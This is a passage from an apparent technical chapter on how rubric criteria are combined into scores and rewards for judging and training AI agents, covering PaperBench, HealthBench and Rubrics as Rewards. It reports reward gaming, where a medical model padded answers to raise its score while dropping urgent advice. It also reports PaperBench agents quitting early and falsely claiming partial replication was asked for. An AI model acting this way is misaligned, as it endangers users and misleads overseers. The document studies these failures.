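Let *sᵢ* be 1 if criterion *i* passes and 0 if it fails, and let *wᵢ* be its weight. Suppose the designer gives cost a weight of 3, direct flights 2, quiet 4 and free cancellation 1. The common rules treat the itinerary with the noisy room as follows:

| Rule | Formula | Result when only quiet fails |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | *s₁* × *s₂* × … × *sₙ* | 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, a fail |
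| Weighted sum | Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* | (3 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.6 |
| Threshold | Pass if the weighted sum is at least *t* | A pass if *t* = 0.5 |
| Must-pass criteria | Product of the must-pass verdicts × weighted sum | 0 if quiet is a must-pass criterion, 0.6 if only cost is |
| One judgement of the whole list | None | Depends on the judge |

Under the last rule, a person or a language model reads the itinerary and the whole list, then gives a single score. The judge can consider how the criteria interact, but nobody can calculate the score from the separate verdicts.

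A threshold can make a criterion compulsory without anyone stating that it is. An itinerary with a noisy room can score at most 0.6, so any threshold above 0.6 makes a quiet room compulsory. A threshold above 0.9 makes even free cancellation compulsory, which is the same as requiring every criterion to pass.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. An itinerary gets 0.6 if it fails only on quiet, and also if it fails on both cost and cancellation, so by choosing these weights the designer has rated the two trips equally good. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, describe such weights as rates at which one criterion substitutes for another. A traveller who has only 2,000 euros would reject the rate for cost, because no amount of quiet makes an unaffordable trip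 possible, so cost should be a must-pass criterion for her.

### Passing labels up a hierarchy of softgoals

Engineers often have no numbers for the early requirements of a system. The softgoal framework lets them use labels instead. A goal is "satisficed" if there is support for it and none against it, "denied" if the reverse is true, "conflicting" if there is support on both sides and "undetermined" if there is none on either. Engineers label the lowest goals first, then work upward. Each link in the graph is positive or negative, depending on whether the lower goal helps or harms the higher one:

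| Label of the lower goal | Passed up a positive link | Passed up a negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficed | Inconclusive support | Denied |
| Denied | Denied | Inconclusive support |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Conflicting | An engineer decides | An engineer decides |

If all the sub-goals of a goal are satisficed, the goal is satisficed too. Otherwise, an engineer replaces any inconclusive support with one of four labels, and the goal takes the lowest-ranked label it has received. "Conflicting" ranks lowest, "undetermined" is next, and "satisficed" and "denied" share the highest rank.

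In *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, van Lamsweerde applies these rules to software that schedules meetings. The software can find out when people are free by emailing them or reading their electronic calendars. Email is slower but more accurate. With email, "fast scheduling" receives "denied" from one sub-goal because people reply late, and inconclusive support from another because accurate answers reduce rescheduling. An engineer might turn this support into "undetermined", which makes the merged label "undetermined" too. The same thing happens elsewhere in the graph, and the top goal, effective meeting scheduling, ends up undetermined, as it does with calendars. Van Lamsweerde concludes that labels quickly become inconclusive as they move up the graph.

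*Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) keeps the evidence for and against a goal separate at every level. Each goal has one value for satisfaction and another for denial, and each value is full, partial or none. For an AND-decomposition, the parent takes the lowest satisfaction and the highest denial among its sub-goals. A weaker "+" link passes up at most partial evidence.

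The verdict on the noisy itinerary then depends on which links the designer has drawn. If the four criteria form an AND-decomposition of "restful", there is full evidence of denial and none of satisfaction. If each criterion has only a "+" link to "restful", there is partial evidence of both, which Giorgini and colleagues call a weak conflict. A weak conflict shows the traveller that there are points for and against the trip, which a score of 0.6 does not, but it doesn't settle whether she should book.

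To choose between the options for the meeting scheduler, van Lamsweerde returns to a weighted sum, but derives each score from something measurable:

score = 1 − |target − expected value| / maximum acceptable value

For example, the ideal number of messages to each participant is 0 and the most anyone will accept is 4. Email needs 2, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Accuracy has a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3, and two other softgoals 0.1 each. Email has the highest total, 0.74, followed by calendars at 0.55 and assuming that everyone is free on working days at 0.45.

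The ranking still depends on the weights. If speed had a weight of 0.5 and accuracy 0.3, email and calendars would tie at 0.66, and the assumption about working days would score 0.63.

### Partial satisfaction as a probability

Letier and van Lamsweerde object that many such scores don't correspond to anything in the world. If a model gives "fast ambulance response" a satisfaction of 0.7, nobody can say what would show that the figure is wrong. Asking people to compare criteria in pairs allows a check on whether their weights are consistent, but no observation shows that the weights were correct, even after a system is in use.

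Their alternative is to express partial satisfaction as a probability that somebody can check. The goal of their main example, an ambulance service, is for an ambulance to reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes. No service always manages this, so the official target was 95% of cases, together with 50% within 8 minutes. The designer identifies a quantity that shows how well the service meets the goal, here the response time, then writes an equation linking it to quantities for the sub-goals:

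response time = time to mobilise an ambulance + expected journey time + delay on the way

Given a probability distribution for each quantity on its right side, the equation determines the distribution of the response time, and therefore the share of incidents reached within 14 minutes.

In this example, time saved on the road can make up for time lost in mobilising. The sub-goals are to mobilise an ambulance within 3 minutes and to choose one less than 11 minutes away. If mobilising takes 4 minutes but the ambulance is only 6 minutes away, it arrives after 10 minutes unless something delays it. An "all must pass" rule would count this as a failure because mobilisation was late, even though the ambulance met the 14-minute limit.

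In other parts of the same ambulance service, success in one part does not make up for failure in another. The patient gets no help if the control room mobilises no ambulance, if it sends one to the wrong place, or if the ambulance fails to arrive. Letier and van Lamsweerde join these failures with "or", so any one of them is enough for the response to the incident to fail. Which rule applies to which sub-goals depends on how the ambulance service works.

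They compare three designs, using plausible but invented figures for the lower-level quantities:

| Design | Within 8 minutes | Within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based control room | 30% | 84% |
| Software takes calls and allocates ambulances | 47% | 93% |
| Software also mobilises the crews | 52% | 95% |

Only the third design meets both targets, and by a narrow margin. With worse information about which ambulances are free and more failed mobilisations, its figures drop to 45% and 90%. The calculations are too rough to predict how a real service would perform, and Letier and van Lamsweerde use them only to compare designs. However, the service can check the estimates against its records once the system is running.

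The calculation also assumes that the lowest-level quantities are independent, and checking this assumption can expose a dangerous design. In a model of a mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that the same water sensor started the pump and raised the alarm if the pump failed. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail together one time in 10,000, but if a faulty sensor causes all the failures, both fail together one time in 100.

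There is no equation for a restful holiday like the one for ambulance response time. A program can add the prices of the flights and the hotel, but nobody knows how many hours of rest a direct flight is worth. The designer therefore has to choose an aggregation rule without the kind of facts that determine the rule for ambulance response time.

### What each rule gives an agent a reason to improve

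When a designer trains an agent on the combined verdict, the rule also determines which improvements the agent gains most from. Suppose that an itinerary from the assistant has a 0.9 probability of passing each of the criteria on cost, flights and cancellation, but only 0.2 of passing the one on quiet, and that these probabilities are independent. If *pᵢ* is the probability of passing criterion *i*, the expected reward under the weighted sum is:

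0.3*p*(cost) + 0.2*p*(flights) + 0.4*p*(quiet) + 0.1*p*(cancellation)

Each extra unit of probability on quiet adds 0.4 to the expected reward, and each extra unit on cost adds 0.3. Raising the probability on quiet from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore add 0.04.

Under "all must pass", the expected reward is the product of the four probabilities, about 0.146. The value of an extra unit on one criterion is the product of the other three probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for quiet and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 for cost.

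| Rule | Cost | Flights | Quiet | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All must pass | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.729 | 0.162 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.189 | 0.002 |

Under the weighted sum, improving quiet is worth only a third more than improving cost, so the assistant does better by looking for savings if quiet rooms are twice as hard to find. Under "all must pass", improving quiet is worth 4.5 times as much as improving cost, so the assistant has a strong reason to work on quiet, its weakest criterion.

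The threshold has the opposite effect, even though quiet has the largest weight. An itinerary with a noisy room can still pass, but only if it meets both the cost and flight criteria. The assistant rarely finds a quiet room, so it gains most by making sure it meets those two. A designer who chose 0.5 as a lenient pass mark might not expect it to discourage the search for quiet rooms.

"All must pass" gives this strong incentive only when the other criteria usually pass. If all four probabilities were 0.2, a small increase in any one of them would raise their product by only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 times that increase. A beginner that fails almost every criterion would therefore gain very little from getting one right.

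### A model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests whether a weighted sum leads real models to neglect what matters most. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical questions. Each question typically had 20 to 30 criteria. A second language model judged the answer on each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of these verdicts. The researchers repeated the training three times.

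They then measured two things on HealthBench, a public set of health questions with criteria for marking the answers. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, the kind of score that training was raising. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by clearly telling her to go to hospital.

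Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy or unclear that it distracts the user from seeking that care.

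The researchers had found the incentive before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore omit the key advice, mention one more test or disease, and still receive a higher reward.

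ProRubric sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. A language model rewrites each group as a paragraph ending with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. A group passes only if the answer meets all its criteria and the failure clause does not apply. The reward is the sum of the group verdicts, each weighted by the combined weight of the group's criteria.

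For the holiday, a designer might group quiet with direct flights (total weight 6) and cost with cancellation (total weight 4). An itinerary that fails only on quiet then scores 0.4 instead of 0.6. With the probabilities above, an extra unit on quiet is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and an extra unit on cost is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Improving quiet is worth 1.5 times as much as improving cost, against about 1.33 times under the weighted sum and 4.5 times under "all must pass".

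Training with ProRubric gave a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. It also gave better results than the weighted sum for an 8-billion-parameter model, with an appropriateness of 45.8 instead of 29.5. In response to the message about the baby's fever, the ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

### How much of the fall the weighted sum explains

Several other things could have caused the fall in appropriateness, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests them by changing one part of the training at a time:

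| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. The new weighting tripled the importance of critical criteria, gave none to duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests, but it did not help either. Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss.

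The choice of judge changes the size of the fall but not its direction. The figures above come from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose verdicts agree with physicians' labels almost as closely as the average physician's do. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores, but it also ranked the untrained model first (33.7) and the model trained on the weighted sum last (14.4). Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, the fall was only 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they compared pairs without a list of criteria.

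These results are good evidence that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points did harm. They are weaker evidence that grouping the criteria is the remedy, because asking the judge for one score for the whole list worked just as well. Giving each group partial credit also worked about as well as requiring everything in it to pass, so the researchers do not claim that the stricter rule is better.

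The content of the list matters as well as the rule for combining the verdicts. With the weighted sum unchanged, adding a single criterion for whether the response answered the question, stayed on topic and suited the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion is very close to what the physicians' criteria check.

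The model trained with ProRubric still scores far below its 54.1 from before training. One reason is that passing some groups can make up for failing another, just as with individual criteria. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the group on recognising an emergency, which has a weight of 59, but passes the others still earns 174/233, or about 75% of the reward. The ProRubric model's answers were also more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

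*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that cover little. Another of its experiments casts doubt on this explanation by showing that a model can improve its coverage without giving less appropriate answers. A model trained to imitate good example answers, without any reward, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on coverage, though it lost more ground than ProRubric on tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

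The reversal also did not happen in every subject. The researchers trained separate models for science, general dialogue and writing, and judged all four subjects by the same general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Appropriateness changed as follows:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
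| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rules. When two language models compared whole answers without a list, both preferred the trained writing model's answers almost every time. They also preferred the trained dialogue model's, even though its appropriateness had fallen. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model's longer, more complete answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's.

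The criteria explain part of the difference. Many medical criteria can be met by mentioning something, but the science criteria often require a derivation, so a mention earned nothing there. This doesn't explain why the reward for adding unrequested material was nearly as large in writing as in medicine, and the researchers leave that question open. The science lists were also shorter, with 7 or 8 criteria per question compared with around 30 in the other subjects. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the list.

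### The case for adding up points

A weighted sum gives a learner credit for partial success. When the researchers merged all the criteria for a medical question into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers compared in training received identical rewards. As with the travel planner, training subtracts the set's average from each reward, so identical rewards leave nothing to learn from. The holiday assistant would have the same problem. If each itinerary has a probability of 0.146 of passing all four criteria, then in about 28% of sets of eight, no itinerary passes them all. If the assistant found a quiet room only one time in 50, that figure would be 89%.

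Adding up points also limits the damage from a verifier's mistakes. If a verifier judges 95% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent, it would pass a flawless answer on all 30 criteria only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The same answer would earn 95% of the points on average if the criteria carried equal points. A longer list therefore makes "all must pass" less reliable unless the verifier improves.

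For some tasks, the goal is to cover many points. ResearchQA tests how fully an answer covers the research on a question, and there the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric, by 62.9 to 61.1 for the smaller model and 65.8 to 64.9 for the larger. The gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, but it arose plausibly because ProRubric's model tended to summarise the main methods and leave out rarer ones, which a reader would want in a complete survey.

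A designer can combine the rules, for instance by making a few criteria compulsory and adding up points for the rest. To decide whether a holiday criterion such as quiet should be compulsory, the designer can ask the traveller what would make up for a noisy room. If she would accept the noise to save 300 euros, quiet belongs in the sum, and her answer helps to set its weight. If she says nothing would make up for it, quiet should be compulsory.

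## Writing checkable criteria for language-model agents

Four criteria were enough for the restful holiday, but a list for judging whether an agent has reproduced a research paper can have hundreds. Experts or a language model can write such a list, or an agent can write it with its user before starting work.

### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark students' work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds by how finely each divides the judgement:

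- A **holistic** rubric asks for one overall verdict, such as how restful an itinerary is on a scale from 1 to 10.
- An **analytic** rubric asks for a separate score on each of several qualities, such as sleep, free time and ease of travel.
- An **atomic** rubric asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hotel room is rated quiet.

Chen and colleagues regard the holistic kind as a forerunner of rubrics, because it doesn't divide quality into parts. The four criteria for the holiday form an atomic rubric.

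Replacing a score with a yes-or-no question moves a decision from the judge to the writer of the rubric. A judge who rates a room for sleep from 1 to 5 has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. If the criterion is "the room is at least 200 metres from the nearest bar", the writer has already chosen the threshold. Two judges with the same map should then agree on whether the room meets it, even if the writer chose the wrong distance.

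A rubric can cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final output. Suppose the assistant leaves out the hotel tax but counts the luggage fee twice, and the two mistakes cancel out. The assistant would pass a criterion about the total but fail one about the steps, such as "the assistant counts every charge exactly once". The criterion about the steps reveals a fault that will probably matter on the next trip.

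Chen and colleagues want the criteria in a rubric to be independent of each other, so that a judge can check each one separately. This is hard when one piece of work depends on another, as in most research.

### Experts write the rubric: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. Each agent receives one of 20 papers from a 2024 conference and must reproduce its experiments, writing all the code itself, including a script that runs everything and produces the results. The agent can search the internet but cannot use the original researchers' code or see the grading rubric.

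For each paper, two research engineers at OpenAI drafted a rubric in the form of a tree, and one of the paper's authors checked it. This took many tens of hours per paper. The engineers kept dividing each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 criteria at the bottom, which Starace and colleagues call leaves. The number of leaves per tree ranges from 69 to 1,963.

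One of the papers introduces a method called FRE, which helps an agent pursue new goals without further training. Part of the method is an encoder, a network that turns information about rewards into a compact code. One branch of the rubric runs as follows, from the top down:

1. The agent has reproduced the paper.
2. It has implemented the necessary methods.
3. It has implemented the FRE model.
4. It has implemented the model's encoder-decoder network.
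5. It has implemented the encoder.
6. The encoder sorts rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 32 and rounding down.

A judge can look for the last item in the code. For example, a rescaled reward of 0.7 is multiplied by 32 to give 22.4 and goes into bin 22. Even this criterion is not quite exact, because a reward of exactly 1 goes into bin 32, which makes 33 bins counting from 0. A programmer who puts this reward into bin 31 has followed the evident intention of having 32 bins but not the wording, and the judge has to decide whether to pass the code.

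Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and each parent's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose the encoder has three leaves with weights of 1, 1 and 2, and the agent's code passes the first two:

encoder = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5

If the decoder has the same weight as the encoder and scores 1, the encoder-decoder network scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The leaf about bins, with a weight of 1, makes up a quarter of the encoder's score and an eighth of the network's. If the network counts for half of the model, the model for half of the methods, and the methods for three-tenths of the whole, this leaf contributes just under 1% of the final score. (The real leaf does have a weight of 1, but most of the other numbers in this example are invented.)

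Starace and colleagues hold that satisfying everything below a requirement indicates that the agent has met the requirement, so a judge needs to grade only the leaves. This resembles the entailment condition, but it depends on the judgement of the engineers and the paper's author instead of a proof. They also accept that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid. Changing the weights could considerably change the score of an agent that passes only some leaves, though an agent that passes all of them would still score 100%.

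### What the leaves of PaperBench measure

The leaves ask three kinds of question. The table gives the number of each kind, the accuracy of the language model that judged them (its F1 score), and the scores of the best AI agent in the main experiment and of the best human attempts:

| Type of leaf | Question | Leaves | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to do this correctly? | 3,674 | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
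| Execution | Did this step happen when the code ran? | 4,076 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | 566 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Only about 7% of the leaves check whether the results match, although Starace and colleagues say that matching the results replicates the paper by definition. They added the other leaves to give credit for partial progress. Correct code would produce the right results, but nobody can be sure that complicated code is correct without running it, so a rubric needs more than leaves about code. Starace and colleagues therefore run each agent's script on a fresh machine before grading, which also helps to distinguish real results from numbers that the agent typed in.

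The leaves are far from independent. An agent that omits the script fails every execution and result-match leaf, which on the largest rubric means 1,837 of the 1,963 leaves.

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files. To measure its accuracy, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's on each leaf. The judge's overall F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. Grading a replication cost about 66 dollars, compared with an estimated 1,200 dollars for a human expert. Using the larger model o1 increased the F1 only to 0.84 but raised the cost to 830 dollars.

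The judge was least accurate on code, where the agents earned nearly all their points. The highest overall score among the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%, therefore depends mostly on the judge's least accurate grades. People with or studying for a PhD in machine learning did better, though they also matched few of the published results. Their best attempts at three of the papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers.

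In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, reported scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Code-Dev, an easier version of the benchmark that grades only the leaves about code and never runs the code. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, though with a different judge, so that score is a fairer starting point for comparison than 21.0%.

The improvement is still large, but it is weaker evidence of replication ability than the name PaperBench suggests. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.48, between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full test. They also warned that future models might have seen the original researchers' code during training, because most of it is online. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on another variant with only ten of the papers, so anyone comparing PaperBench scores has to check which version produced them.

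### Ten criteria for each conversation: HealthBench

PaperBench has about 416 criteria per task but only 20 tasks. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, covers many more situations in less detail. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that it contains 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of criteria at 48,000, or roughly ten per conversation.

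The message "My baby has a fever", which the medical model trained on a weighted sum answered badly, shows why each conversation needs its own criteria. The parent has given neither the baby's age nor its temperature. A general criterion such as "the answer is thorough" would favour a long list of possible illnesses, which could easily fail the physicians' criterion about wordy advice. Even an atomic rubric can leave a good deal to the judge, who answers that criterion with a yes or a no but still has to decide how long is too long.

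According to the survey, leading models doubled their average score on HealthBench within a year. However, their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. An average over thousands of conversations can hide such failures. In Qwen's tests, Qwen3.8-Max scored 60.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.3, but these averages don't show how either model would answer the parent.

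### A model writes the rubric: Rubrics as Rewards

Training a model can take tens of thousands of questions, too many for physicians to write criteria for each. Starace and colleagues tried to have language models write the rubrics for PaperBench, but the models struggled to produce reliable ones from start to finish. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI made the task easier by giving the model a reference answer to each question and having it turn that answer into criteria.

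They did this for about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones. They told the model to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The average was 7.5 criteria per question.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to treat severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, then recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The model produced seven criteria, shown here in shortened form with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each label:

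| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | Optional | 0.3 |
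| Does not mention the risks of correcting it too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The criterion about the dose contains the answer, so a judge who knows no medicine can check whether a response recommends about 150 units, but not whether it "recommends a safe dose". Gunjal and colleagues asked for such criteria so that a judge could apply each one without outside knowledge. But the judge then enforces whatever the reference answer contains. A correct response fails if the reference is wrong, and a doctor with good reasons for a different first dose also fails.

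Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. One is the weighted sum. The weights for this question add up to 5.3, so a response that meets every criterion except the one about the dose earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 81% of the reward, without answering the question of how much to give. The instructions to the model describe an essential criterion as one that a response must meet to be valid, but failing this one reduces the reward by only 19%.

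The other way is to show the judge the whole list, with the labels, and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. This lets the judge give a very low score for a missing dose alone, but doesn't require it to.

The last criterion in the table has a different problem, because with a positive weight it would reward a response for leaving out the warning. Gunjal and colleagues explain that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that passing one adds to the reward. But their published example describes the mistake instead, and they instruct the model to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A judge might guess what the writer meant, but a good criterion should not require guessing.

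In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, removing all the pitfalls left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models have difficulty anticipating mistakes. Confusing wording could also explain the result.

### How much the rubric adds to the reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training compared the answers' rewards with one another, as the Trip.com training did with itineraries. The researchers compared this method with training on scores from a judge that had no list.

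The single score based on a list of criteria produced the best results overall. Compared with the judge that had no list, it gave the trained model a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

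The HealthBench result is not fully independent, because GPT-4o mini judged the answers both in training and in the final test. The trained model may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reassuring, since its questions have known answers.

The reference answers could also explain part of the improvement. A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps to separate their effect from the effect of the list:

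| What the training used | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No list of criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| List of criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The experiment compared four versions, with or without a list of criteria and with or without a reference answer. The reference answer went to the judge when there was no list, and to the model that wrote the criteria when there was one. Either the list or the reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and using both adds 12. A developer who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a list to add about 4 points rather than 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest version with a list significantly surpasses the judge that had a reference answer but no list, but the figures in the table differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

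Criteria that physicians wrote gave 34.8%, slightly less than the 35.9% from criteria the model wrote using reference answers. This is encouraging for developers who cannot afford to hire physicians, although someone still has to supply the reference answers. Another comparison suggests that covering more criteria matters more than ranking them by importance. Training on only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, while the full list gave 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them.

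### The agent and its user agree on success before work starts

A person who asks an agent to book a holiday has no reference answer or expert-written rubric for the request. Unless someone states what counts as success, the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

In PaperBench, all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. They usually justified stopping by falsely claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. Starace and colleagues then removed the option of finishing early and told the agents to work one step at a time. Scores rose from 13.2% to 24.4% for o1 and from 2.6% to 8.5% for o3-mini, but fell from 21.0% to 16.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference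 came from stopping too soon.

Zhou observed in 2025 that most commercial agents carried out whole tasks with little or no user oversight. The OrchVis design instead has the user review the goals first. If the user changes a goal, the system updates the matching success condition. A separate verifier checks the success conditions while the agents work.

In OrchVis, each goal can have hard constraints, which the result must satisfy, and soft ones, which are preferences. When the evidence is a text or an image, a language model extracts the facts for a program to check, much as in the method of Yu and colleagues. The verifier then reports whether the agents have achieved the goal, along with a score:

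*S* = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + *λ* × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

The number *λ* sets how much preferences count. Suppose a traveller treats cost and direct flights as hard constraints, and a quiet room and free cancellation as soft ones. An itinerary that meets both hard constraints and neither soft one scores 1. An itinerary that is over budget but meets the other three scores 0.5 + *λ*. If *λ* is 0.8, the over-budget itinerary scores 1.3 and ranks higher. Preventing this requires either setting *λ* below 0.5 or treating the hard constraints as must-pass criteria.

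The verifier also checks for conflicts between goals. In Zhou's example, a trip to San Francisco includes a flight and an evening show whose times clash. Each booking could pass its own test, so only a check of both together would find the problem. The system marks the two goals and suggests repairs. If the traveller rejects them, the system looks for other plans while work on the unaffected parts of the trip continues.

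The traveller's approval is less useful if she doesn't see what the verifier will test. She approves the words "quiet hotel", but the program may check for "a noise rating of at least 4 out of 5". OrchVis shows only the top-level goals until the user opens the lower ones. This makes the screen easier to read, but criteria are most likely to be missing or badly translated at the lower levels. A designer could show the traveller one hotel that barely passes and one that barely fails, and ask whether she agrees with both verdicts.

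Chen and colleagues describe a further step, in which agents generate their own criteria and revise them as the agents improve. This saves people the work of writing criteria. However, an agent that writes the criteria, does the work and grades it could choose criteria it already knows how to meet, so someone else should control at least one of these steps.

### Do separate verdicts agree better with experts?

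A judge can read a list of criteria and still give a single score. An experiment on decomposed judging may therefore test the value of the list or the value of a separate verdict on each item, and results differ between the two.

The evidence that a list of criteria helps comes mainly from Gunjal and colleagues. They took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or making the advice vaguer. Language models of various sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10. Models of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had a list of criteria, and the smallest models improved most.

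This test favours lists, because a criterion can catch a missing warning or dose. A list based on a reference answer also tends to favour responses that resemble that answer, though lists written without reference answers still work better than no list. Choosing between two real answers is harder. The evaluator that Qu and colleagues built for travel plans agreed with experts hardly more often than the best language model did alone.

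Better agreement matters in training only if it produces a better model. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with four different judges, each with and without a list, and then measured the trained model's score:

| Judge used in training | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

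The list clearly helped the smallest judge but made almost no difference for the 14-billion-parameter one. Every judge did better with a list, as Gunjal and colleagues emphasise, but a gain of 0.1 points is no evidence of a benefit. The gains also don't shrink steadily as the judges get larger, so size alone can't explain the differences.

There is less evidence for judging each criterion separately. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, models trained with a single score for the whole list did better than models trained with the sum of separate verdicts, and the medical experiments with ProRubric suggested the same. However, these experiments evaluated the trained models and did not measure how often each scoring method agreed with experts about the same answer.

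Starace and colleagues made a more direct comparison, but on only one replication attempt. They merged all the leaves below the third level of its rubric into larger items and asked the judge to score each item between 0 and 1. The total score was close to the total from grading every leaf, and grading cost a tenth as much. They call the result preliminary and report that the method sometimes worked badly. They expect rubrics to need less detail as judges become more reliable.

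Detailed verdicts also let people check the judge. An expert who doubts an overall score of 0.4 for a replication may need a day or more to grade the attempt again. But if the verdict is that the encoder sorts rewards into the wrong number of bins, the expert can open the file and check.

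## When every part passes and the whole fails

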